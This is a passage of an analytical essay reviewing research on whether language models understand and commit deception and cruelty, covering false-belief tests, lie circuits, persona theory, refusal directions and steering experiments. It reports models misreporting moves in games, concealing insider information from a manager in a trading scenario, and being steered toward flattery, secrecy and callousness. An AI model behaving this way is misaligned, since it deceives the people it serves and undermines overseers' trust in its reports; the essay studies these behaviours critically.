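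The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after it moved. They also tried short Python programs in which one variable either keeps a list's old values or changes along with the list. Qwen used largely the same attention heads in all three cases. Steering with a direction taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs 111% as much as steering with one from the belief stories, and a direction from the programs changed them 75% as much.

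This is good evidence that these models hadn't just memorised stories about Maxi, because a Python program has no characters. Sahin and colleagues also found no mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds, although they can't rule one out. People seem to have one, since a region towards the back of the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

A general mechanism for noticing that a record is out of date may be enough for a classic false-belief test like Maxi's, where the world changes and the belief stays the same. A lie changes the belief instead. In the dog story, the dog stays where it is, and the younger boy's belief changes because of what he is told. Hagendorff showed that models can follow such stories, but Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the same heads are responsible when a character hears something false.

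### What a model would need in order to lie

A model has to represent other people's beliefs to follow a lie, but to tell one it needs a belief of its own and an intention to make someone believe something else. Hagendorff thinks language models have no intentions, so his prompts supplied the goal of stopping the burglar. When he removed the goal and made the burglar an ordinary visitor, ChatGPT and GPT-4 still gave misleading answers 17% of the time. Telling the models to imagine rivals and scheme against them raised this to 63%. He takes the 17% as a sign of slight misalignment, but a misleading answer given without a goal may just be a mistake.

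Taylor and Bergen compared games in which a false message could benefit a model with games in which it couldn't. All 18 models misreported their own moves in at least some games, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning tended to misreport more often. This pattern looks more like deception than random error would, but it doesn't show what the models were trying to do.

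*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play when its owner opens it. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

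Even when a reply isn't a reflex, the same words can have several explanations. Suppose the younger boy asks the assistant on the vet's website where his dog is, and it answers, "Your parents have given him away." The assistant may have read in its instructions that the family has found the dog a new home, in which case it may believe this and be making an honest mistake. The instructions may resemble the opening of a story about a sinister vet, and the assistant may be writing the next line, as a novelist would. Or it may have a record showing the dog in kennel 4, take the boy to be real, and want him to stop asking. It is lying only in this last case.

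Smith and colleagues found examples of the first two. When their instructions told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so the plain statement seems to have changed what it believed about itself. Another test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. It assured him that all was well, but it also described its steady voice and unmoving face, as if writing a thriller. In tests of this kind, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked.

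In another example, a user claimed to be making a bioweapon and asked Gemma 3 to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The model gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

Asking more questions can expose a role-play but is less useful against a lie, because a determined liar gives the same answers as someone who is honestly mistaken. It is better evidence if the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead. But a lie detector tested only on such cases might miss lies that a model tells without writing down its intention.

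### What would count as a model's belief

Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, which he called the intentional stance. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. The evidence would be its behaviour across many situations. If the vet's assistant tells the boy that his dog has gone, and then orders the dog's dinner for kennel 4, it believes the dog is still there.

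Representationalists think a belief is an internal state that stands for what the system believes, such as a sentence in a language of thought, so successful prediction isn't enough to convince them. Researchers would also have to find the assistant's representation of the dog in kennel 4 and, ideally, show that it led to the dinner order. The experiment with Othello discs shows what this kind of evidence could look like. Dennett would count such a state as evidence of the belief, but he thinks a system could have the belief without it. Researchers can also avoid the question, as Taylor and Bergen do, by defining deception without mentioning belief.

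Dennett's approach works well for animals because their desires are fairly obvious. A dog that stares at a kitchen counter probably believes there is food on it, because dogs want food. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two of the three allows a reasonable guess at the other. A language model's desires, if it has any, are much less clear. Its beliefs also change more easily with context than an animal's do, and a chat assistant can act only by producing more words. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that can take other actions, since an action can contradict a statement.

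### Known falsehoods and honest mistakes

On both accounts, a model that knowingly gives a false answer should differ from one that is simply wrong. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured honest error by asking the model questions directly and counting how often it was wrong. They then told it to lie when answering questions it could normally get right, such as what the capital of Australia is.

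The model's middle layers were already producing candidate answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" while it processed the few formatting markers between the user's question and its reply. The researchers call this rehearsal. By blocking connections one group at a time, they traced how the model combined the subject of the question with the instruction to lie, then used the result to begin its answer. They didn't find this pattern when the model told the truth.

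Lying depended on only a few of the model's attention heads. The test questions were ones the model almost always answered correctly when asked directly and falsely when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced false answers to the rate of honest mistakes. Since the model could then answer correctly, it must have kept the correct answer while preparing the false one. In another example, it described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya, but with 20 heads switched off it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

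This is evidence that the model had something like a belief, but not that it intended to deceive. A user who types "Tell a lie" knows that the answer will be false, so the model isn't misleading anyone when it complies. The 12 heads may just be needed to follow an instruction to give wrong answers. Huan and colleagues also found directions for different kinds of lie, including white lies, malicious lies and lies by omission, so the model distinguishes them internally.

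### Looking for lies that nobody asked for

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in models that had been given no reason to deceive. The models had to say whether one person in a puzzle could contact another. In these puzzles, if Lucy can contact Brenda, and Brenda can contact Brandon, then Lucy can contact Brandon. Some puzzles had a complete chain of contacts between the two people, while others had one missing link.

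The Deceptive Intention Score measures whether a model favours one kind of answer. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones, averaged over normal and reversed questions to cancel out any preference for the word "yes". A model with no preference scores zero, while one that answered 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones correctly in both wordings would score ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

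The Deceptive Behavior Score measures inconsistency. After asking about a long broken chain, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch of it that included the same missing link. The score is roughly the proportion of cases in which the model got the long question wrong and the short one right. The researchers treat the short answer as the model's actual belief.

In most of the 16 models, both scores rose as the chains got longer. The inconsistency appeared at 5 names in phi-4, a smaller model, and at 20 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is proof, since a high intention score could come from a consistent mistake and a high behaviour score from guessing on hard questions. But they regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception.

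They are probably wrong about this, because a single ordinary weakness could raise both scores. Suppose a careful person reads 40 shuffled facts and assumes the chain is complete unless she notices a gap. She will often miss a gap, so she will do better on complete chains than on broken ones. When a shorter question draws her attention to the right place, she will notice the gap and change her answer. She would score high on both measures without trying to deceive anyone. It is also unclear what a model would gain by inventing a link between Lucy and Brandon.

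### Whether it matters what the other person knows

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar objection to Wu and colleagues and proposes stricter tests. A machine could use one coin toss to determine whether it trades on secret information and another to determine whether it admits it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and then deny it. A transcript would look deceptive, but nothing in the machine would have selected the denial because of its effect on anyone.

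Language models can produce misleading transcripts in a similar way. Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named different options in different runs, even though the runs had been identical until then. They hadn't chosen an option before the question, so a model that changed its answer wouldn't have been lying. When the prompt gave them a secret choice, they reported it almost every time. Models also pick words partly at random, so they sometimes give a false answer even when they assign the true one a higher probability.

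For a stronger test, Shkolnikov adapted an earlier experiment in which a model plays Alpha, a stock-trading system. Alpha gets a tip about an unannounced merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information, and Alpha answers. In one version Amy doesn't know what prompted the trade, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Alpha neither gains nor loses money by concealing the tip.

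Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models concealed more when concealment could work, which is the kind of evidence the whining dog's owner would look for. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. For Qwen, it was 25 points with a positive wording and 1 point with a negative one. The sentence saying that Amy knew also repeated that the tip came before the public announcement, and this repetition alone might have made "yes" more likely. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

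Other results make it harder to say what the models were aiming at. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money, though less than when it would protect the gains. A trader who wanted money would have concealed less when doing so would lose money. The models may have been acting like a stereotypical greedy trader rather than trying to maximise returns. Suggesting a specific way to mislead Amy as well as giving a motive raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only a motive.

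Shkolnikov concludes that nobody has yet shown that a model's deceptive aim came from the model itself rather than from its prompt or training. This is probably true, but it bears more on whether the model is an independent agent than on whether it lied. The older boy would still be lying if a bigger child forced him to, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the aim to come from someone else. The more serious doubt is whether the model was trying to mislead anyone or only writing what Alpha would tell Amy.

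### Why the concept is easier than the act

A model trained on text can learn the concept of deception more easily than the concept of cruelty, because a deception can be described without mentioning feelings. Writers also usually make clear who believes what so that readers can follow the plot. Researchers agree more easily on what Maxi believes in the false-belief test than on whether an act was cruel, so they can test a model's understanding and look for the mechanism behind it.

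Lying is harder to attribute to a model because it requires evidence about the model's own beliefs and aims, not just those of the people in a story. Cruelty may be easier to attribute in one respect, since indifference is enough for Regan's second kind, and the models in HarvestBench often seemed indifferent. (Whether something that can't care about anything counts as indifferent is another question.)

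A case of lying would be convincing if the model's actions showed that it believed the dog was in kennel 4, it told a boy it believed was real that the dog had gone, and it stopped saying so once it learned that he had seen the dog. The trading experiment comes fairly close, but the models may have thought of Amy only as a character.

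## Whether recognising harm and being inclined to it are separate inside a model

To write the older boy well, a novelist must understand why he picks the dog, how his brother will interpret "because of you", and how a boy who is enjoying himself would try to hide it. Understanding these things doesn't make her cruel. If a language model resembles her, it could know as much about cruelty as any novelist and still treat its users kindly.

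Comparing a model to a novelist would also explain why models' conduct changes so easily. The models in HarvestBench flattened pigs or spared them depending on the briefing, and the trading models may have misled Amy only because Alpha, the character they were playing, would. But a novelist also has a character of her own, and it is less clear who or what the author is when a model writes.

### Predicting writers and characters

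Knowing who wrote a text makes the rest of it easier to predict. Andreas (2022) demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones.

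The new articles contradicted each other, as the originals did, but each one read like the work of a single author. About 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. By the fifth statement of an article, a probe identified the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote as that kind of author would 89% of the time.

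Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it can't keep to one view of its tiny world. But it learned what each kind of author believes and could write as any of them. If the encyclopedia had been about raising children, and some of its authors had thought that a bit of cruelty toughens boys, the network would have learned their opinions and their opponents' equally well.

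Andreas argues that language models infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who write or appear in ordinary text. In a story that a GPT-3 model completed, Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The same model wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, although she had always made it for them. A writer with consistent beliefs wouldn't write that, so the model's grasp of its characters was patchy.

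Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish the simulator, which is the network and the process that picks its words, from the characters it produces. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. They deny that the simulator is "some sort of Machiavellian entity" that plays characters for its own purposes. On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user is playing a character who makes threats, and has no true self to reveal.

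Shanahan and colleagues also suggest how to tell different kinds of false statement apart. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary when someone repeats the question. If it has learned something false or out of date, it will keep giving much the same answer. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep saying that France are the champions.

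A deceptive character may also give the same answer each time, but it has to adapt to what each listener knows. Suppose a model plays a dishonest car dealer. If a buyer knows the car's mileage, the model should mislead them about its age, and if a buyer knows the age, it should mislead them about the mileage. An investigator can expose the deception by playing both buyers. Shkolnikov used the same principle when he compared an Amy who had seen the tip with one who hadn't.

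The distinction between simulator and character is clearest in base models, which Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss. They acknowledge that post-training may make it less clear. They also warn that the distinction offers little reassurance, because a user who sends money to a swindler played by a model still loses the money.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, extend this account to chat assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas, during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users of a chat assistant are mostly talking to that character.

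In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that, unknown to her, he has been pursuing for months. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Post-training doesn't erase this knowledge, so the model can still use it when it writes the Assistant's replies.

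On this account, understanding belongs to the model, which predicts every character, while dispositions belong to the character it is enacting. The model could use the same understanding of guilt to write the older boy's lie and the Assistant's advice to his mother. A character can know less than the model, just as a six-year-old in a novel knows less than the novelist, but it can't know more. As Marks and colleagues point out, an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who make the same mistake.

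Some of the evidence comes from assistants' odd behaviour. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded this. The most likely explanation is that the model had based its idea of a shopkeeper on human shopkeepers.

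Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction inside language models that tracks how much a model is behaving like an AI assistant. Steering models away from the assistant end seemed to make them stop identifying as AIs. This direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones, so post-training apparently didn't create the emotion concepts.

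The Assistant seems to have a special place among a model's characters. Post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise their own writing, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets as the Assistant recognising itself. On this view, to the extent that a post-trained model has a self, that self is the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that personas are stable regions in a space of possible characters, each with its own coherent set of dispositions.

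This evidence more strongly supports the claim that assistants are built from what models learn in pretraining than the claim that a single character governs what they do. Any network trained on human writing might slip into talking like a person, even without such a character. Marks and colleagues also note that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find evidence that fits the theory.

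If the theory is broadly right, the answer to "Does it understand cruelty?" may depend on whether "it" means the model or the Assistant. If understanding means being able to use and connect concepts, the model understands cruelty to the extent that it can write both brothers convincingly. If understanding requires caring, the Assistant is the better candidate, because the simulator isn't supposed to care about anything. A model could enact a character who cares very much what happens to the younger boy, but the theory doesn't settle whether that concern would be real.

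### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in a chat assistant that has aims. At one extreme of the possibilities they discuss, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and could drop the mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics "run" people, without wanting anything from it.

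The router is between these. It is a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, and it could serve a purpose that none of the characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics, in which case no character lies because Bob doesn't know what happened.

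Users would be misled in either case, though. Under a definition based only on the listener's beliefs, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues use, the system has deceived them. A developer who checked only whether the character was honest would miss this kind of deception.

Another possibility is that the model is writing a story about the Assistant that takes a bad turn. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a fairly harmless chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord, but his psychology in the first scene need not include a plan to become one.

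Evidence for hidden aims is thin. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly behave like base models, continuing whatever text they are given. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued it as though it were a fragment of a computer file. If the model had hidden aims, its output would presumably have reflected them.

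But there are exceptions. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in the user's voice that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, which the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

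The Assistant's preferences affected these texts even though it wasn't speaking in them. The model itself may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. The model may also have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right. It does count against a strict separation between a neutral author and a character with preferences.

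Longer post-training could also give models new aims that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory didn't become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they didn't measure this.

### Judging harm and refusing to help

If recognising harm is separate from acting on it, researchers should be able to change one inside a model without changing the other. They have tried this most directly with refusals. Earlier researchers found a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request, and people often assumed that this direction also represented whether the request was harmful.

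Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption. They recorded models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after formatting markers. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, when they accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

When a model would accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they resembled those for other requests it would accept. When a model would refuse a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other requests it would refuse at the second. The activations apparently represented whether the request was harmful at the first position, and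 something closer to whether the model would help at the second.

The researchers derived a harmfulness direction from the activations at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. However, steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

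To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues designed what they call the reply inversion task. Models usually begin a refusal with a word like "No" and a helpful answer with one like "Certainly". The task gives these words the opposite significance:

1. The prompt says that a user wants to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
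2. Without steering, the model answers "No", meaning that the cake is harmless.
3. The researchers add the harmfulness direction, and the model switches to "Certainly". It now judges the cake to be harmful, although "Certainly" is normally a word of acceptance.
4. They start again and add the refusal direction instead. The model generally still answers "No", so it seems to go on judging the cake to be harmless.
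5. They repeat the test with a user who wants to make a bomb. The unsteered model answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes this to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

In the last result, pushing the model to refuse makes it answer that a bomb couldn't cause harm. The most likely explanation is that the refusal direction makes the model produce words like "No" whatever they mean in context, while the harmfulness direction changes its judgement of harm.

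This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it also suggests that the label "refusal" may overstate what one of them represents. A person who objected to the question about the bomb would decline to answer it rather than say the bomb was safe. So the experiment separates a judgement of harm from something like a habit of saying no. It can't show whether the judgement is also separate from a deeper reluctance to do harm, if models have one.

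A steered model that refuses to help with a cake resembles Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, whom Pock and colleagues discuss. The treatment that makes violence sicken Alex uses films with classical music on the soundtrack, so afterwards he can't bear Beethoven either. Alex doesn't believe that Beethoven hurts anyone, and the steered model doesn't appear to believe that cakes do, so the refusal in both cases isn't based on a judgement of harm. Before the treatment, Alex knew what violence did to people and was violent anyway.

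Judgement and refusal are more closely connected in models without steering. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so the judgement normally helps to produce the refusal. The influence seems to run mostly one way, since adding the refusal direction generally doesn't change the model's judgement of a harmless request. Training can also weaken the connection. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgements of harm barely changed, which is probably the clearest example of a model's conduct getting worse while its recognition of harm stays the same.

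*HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two directions together, which would be unnecessary if they were already the same. They may also come from different stages of training. Marks and colleagues mention a comparison in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and say that such features often concern behaviour like refusal. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found directions for moral concerns in every base model they examined. A model may therefore learn much of what harm is from books and websites, and only later be trained by its developers to refuse.

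Still, judging a request harmful is much simpler than recognising cruelty. A direction in the model's activations that separates requests about bombs from requests about cakes might not respond at all to the cruelty in a scene where a boy eats cereal in a doorway.

### Making a model callous

A model's refusals show little about how it would treat people when it has a choice. The "Dark Triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) is a better-known example from psychology of understanding without concern. People who score high on these traits tend to recognise what others feel (cognitive empathy) without sharing those feelings or caring about them.

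In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to produce this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model answer 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three concerned manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences. They then amplified these features while the model answered several psychological tests.

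For comparison, they amplified three other features, found by searching labels for words like "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". In another condition, they left the activations alone and told the model it was a deeply Machiavellian person. The questionnaire and behaviour scores below run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | No steering | Features found by comparing characters | Features found by keyword | Told to be Machiavellian |
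|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Antisocial choices in 12 scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Accepted harm for a small benefit | 20% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Accepted harm for a large benefit | 20% | 50% | 56% | 50% |

Steering with the first set of features roughly doubled callousness, while cognitive empathy fell by only 0.42 points. Berg and Lulla compare this to the pattern in people with Dark Triad traits. They also report that the steering left deception unchanged, and suggest that exploiting people and deceiving them depend on different mechanisms in the model. The evidence does not fully support either conclusion.

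The cognitive empathy score is the model's own rating of how well it reads other people, and nobody checked whether it could. Telling the model to be Machiavellian raised this rating from 3.92 to 4.27, but the instruction probably didn't make it better at recognising feelings. Manipulators in novels are proud of how well they read people, so a high rating may just be part of the character. A better test would amplify the same features and give the model stories like the one about Dan and Biscuit, to see whether it could still identify what characters like Dan were doing.

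The effect sizes are also misleading. Berg and Lulla report a Cohen's *d* of 10.62 for the 12 scenarios. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Here the averages differed by 0.77 (2.15 versus 1.38), and the typical spread was about 0.073.

In research on people, a *d* of 0.8 counts as large because people vary a good deal. Berg and Lulla ran the same model on the same questions five times in each condition, with only a little randomness. The answers varied so little that dividing by their spread gave the Machiavellian instruction a *d* of 107. The change of 0.77 on a five-point scale is more informative, and it is moderate.

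The finding about deception is weaker still, partly because only two of the 12 scenarios counted as deception: letting a colleague take the blame, and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The model gave both the lowest possible score with and without steering. Because it started at the bottom of the scale and answered in whole numbers, it could have become somewhat more willing to deceive without its score changing. That can't fully explain the unchanged scores, though, because the score for ignoring bullying also started at 1 and rose to 2 when the researchers amplified one of the features.

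The steered model became much more willing to let a misunderstanding persist when doing so benefited it, with its score rising from 2.0 to 3.6. Berg and Lulla classified this as exploitation, but Chisholm and Feehan would call it deception by omission, like the older boy's silence about the empty basket. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the steered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

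The researchers ran another test of deception, a game in which the model tells a trusting player which of two options is better. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even when told to be a person who manipulates others for personal gain. It seems to have recommended the second option by default. Because the game didn't distinguish that character from an ordinary assistant, it can't show that steering leaves deception untouched. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have made the model especially resistant to lying. That is possible, but this study gives little reason to believe it.

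Berg and Lulla conclude that the features they found by keyword changed how the model described itself but not what it did, because the score for the 12 scenarios stayed flat. But the same features more than doubled the share of moral dilemmas in which the model accepted harm. Suppressing the first set of features, which should have made the model kinder, also raised these shares, to 40% and 36%. Perhaps almost any strong steering disturbs the model's answers to moral dilemmas. Amplifying random features would have tested this, but none of the six conditions did.

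Together, the three features produced an increase of 0.77 on the 12 scenarios, slightly less than the 0.85 total of their separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). Berg and Lulla also argue that the features work together, but they base this on the mistaken claim that the combined effect was greater than the sum of the separate ones.

The study shows that amplifying a few features can make a model choose more selfishly in some situations, such as reporting a colleague's mistake to get ahead. This result also fits the persona selection model, since the researchers found the features by contrasting two characters. But the study doesn't show that the callous character understands other people as well as the kind one.

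### Features for both reading and acting

Other experiments suggest that recognising a kind of conduct and engaging in it are less separate than the author comparison implies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for flattery, secrecy and honesty in Claude 3 Sonnet. These features were active when the model read text about the relevant behaviour, and amplifying them changed how the model itself behaved.

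The flattery feature, for example, responds to film dialogue in which someone extravagantly praises the emperor Nero. The researchers amplified it to five times its usual maximum and gave the model a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally the model pointed out that the saying was old. With the feature amplified, it called the saying brilliant and said it was humbled to be in the user's presence.

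The secrecy feature responds to passages about secret court orders and covert operations. When the researchers amplified it, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. When asked to forget a word, the model normally claimed that it had, which is impossible while it can still see the conversation. When the researchers amplified a feature for openness and honesty, it answered accurately.

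Marks and colleagues describe similar results that Chen and colleagues found a year later for whole character traits. Chen and colleagues identified directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations made the model show that trait. The "evil" vector breaks down into finer features, including ones for psychological manipulation and insults, which were also active on pretraining text that illustrated them. So when the model behaved in an evil way, it drew on the same concepts it had used to process text about other people's evil behaviour.

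Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding too much from the existence of such features. They distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie, and both from actually lying. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum also puts it far outside its normal range. A model that reads a story about courtiers flattering Nero doesn't normally start flattering its users, even though the flattery feature is active.

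One explanation is that the model tracks who has the trait. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude does something like this with emotions. When a model reads about Nero, it may attribute the flattery to the courtier. Steering adds flattery to the activations while the model writes the Assistant's reply, and the Assistant becomes the flatterer.

### Shared concepts and separate dispositions

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's understanding of wrongdoing is separate from its capacity for it. The model seems to use the same concept of secrecy for both. People's knowledge can also serve both purposes. A novelist who knows which remark would hurt a character could use that knowledge to hurt her own brother, but having it doesn't determine whether she will.

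The remaining separation is between a concept and how it affects the behaviour of the character the model is enacting. Zhao and colleagues' retrained models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer led them to refuse. In the coin-toss experiment, by contrast, post-training gave the Assistant preferences that spread to text in which it wasn't speaking. Both results suggest that training can change how a model uses its concepts while leaving the concepts largely unchanged.

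If so, developers probably can't make an assistant honest by removing its concept of lying. An assistant without that concept couldn't warn the younger boy's mother about a con artist, or explain to her what her older son had done. Developers would have to change the Assistant's character instead, and make sure the model's other characters didn't take over at the wrong moment.

The experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests a way to test how far the separation goes. Researchers could switch off the 12 attention heads that their model needed to lie on request, and then ask it about the two brothers. If it could still explain that the older boy was lying, then at least some of the mechanism for telling lies isn't needed for understanding them. If it now called the lie an honest mistake, telling lies and understanding them would be much harder to separate.

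## Whether reading about wrongdoing makes a model do wrong

If a model uses the same concept of secrecy when reading about secrets and when keeping them, its developers have reason to worry about what it reads. Removing cruelty and deception from pretraining text might make the model kinder, or it might only reduce its knowledge of them.

The effect may depend on the kind of text. Some text is itself cruel, such as an abusive forum post. Some describes cruelty or deception in people, such as a novel about the two brothers. Some describes how AI systems behave, such as a science fiction story in which a computer lies to its crew. According to one hypothesis, a model learns what wrongdoing is from all three kinds, but changes its own conduct mainly when it takes the text to be about itself. That would make sense if post-training selects one of the many characters a model can play, as the persona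 selection model proposes.

### Training on abuse

Developers often filter abusive text out of pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that this filtering made models worse at identifying toxic language and at answering most kinds of question. Li and colleagues asked what happens when developers leave the text in and try to correct the model afterwards.

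Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. The models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. Probes for toxicity were also about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one, and more of its attention heads gave very accurate readings.

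The models trained on 4chan data also wrote more toxic text, at least up to a 4chan share of 20%. But steering them away from toxicity worked much better than steering the clean model. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100, and the prediction error shows how much steering damaged their general ability to predict text.

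| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, clean model | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering reduced toxicity more in the model trained partly on 4chan than strong steering did in the model trained only on clean data, and it did less damage. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model was again less toxic at every steering strength, though by a smaller margin. Training data containing about 10% 4chan text worked best.

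Li and colleagues explain this by what they call entanglement. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. If *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*j* ≠ *i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|,

which is the cosine, ignoring its sign, between that direction and the one it overlaps with most. Suppose the directions for cruelty and for family quarrels have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting one unit of cruelty then also removes 0.8 units of family quarrel, and the model gets worse at writing about families. With a cosine of 0.2, it would lose only 0.2 units.

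Li and colleagues measured entanglement in a toy network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is about 0.43 here. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo, so it is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the steering results.

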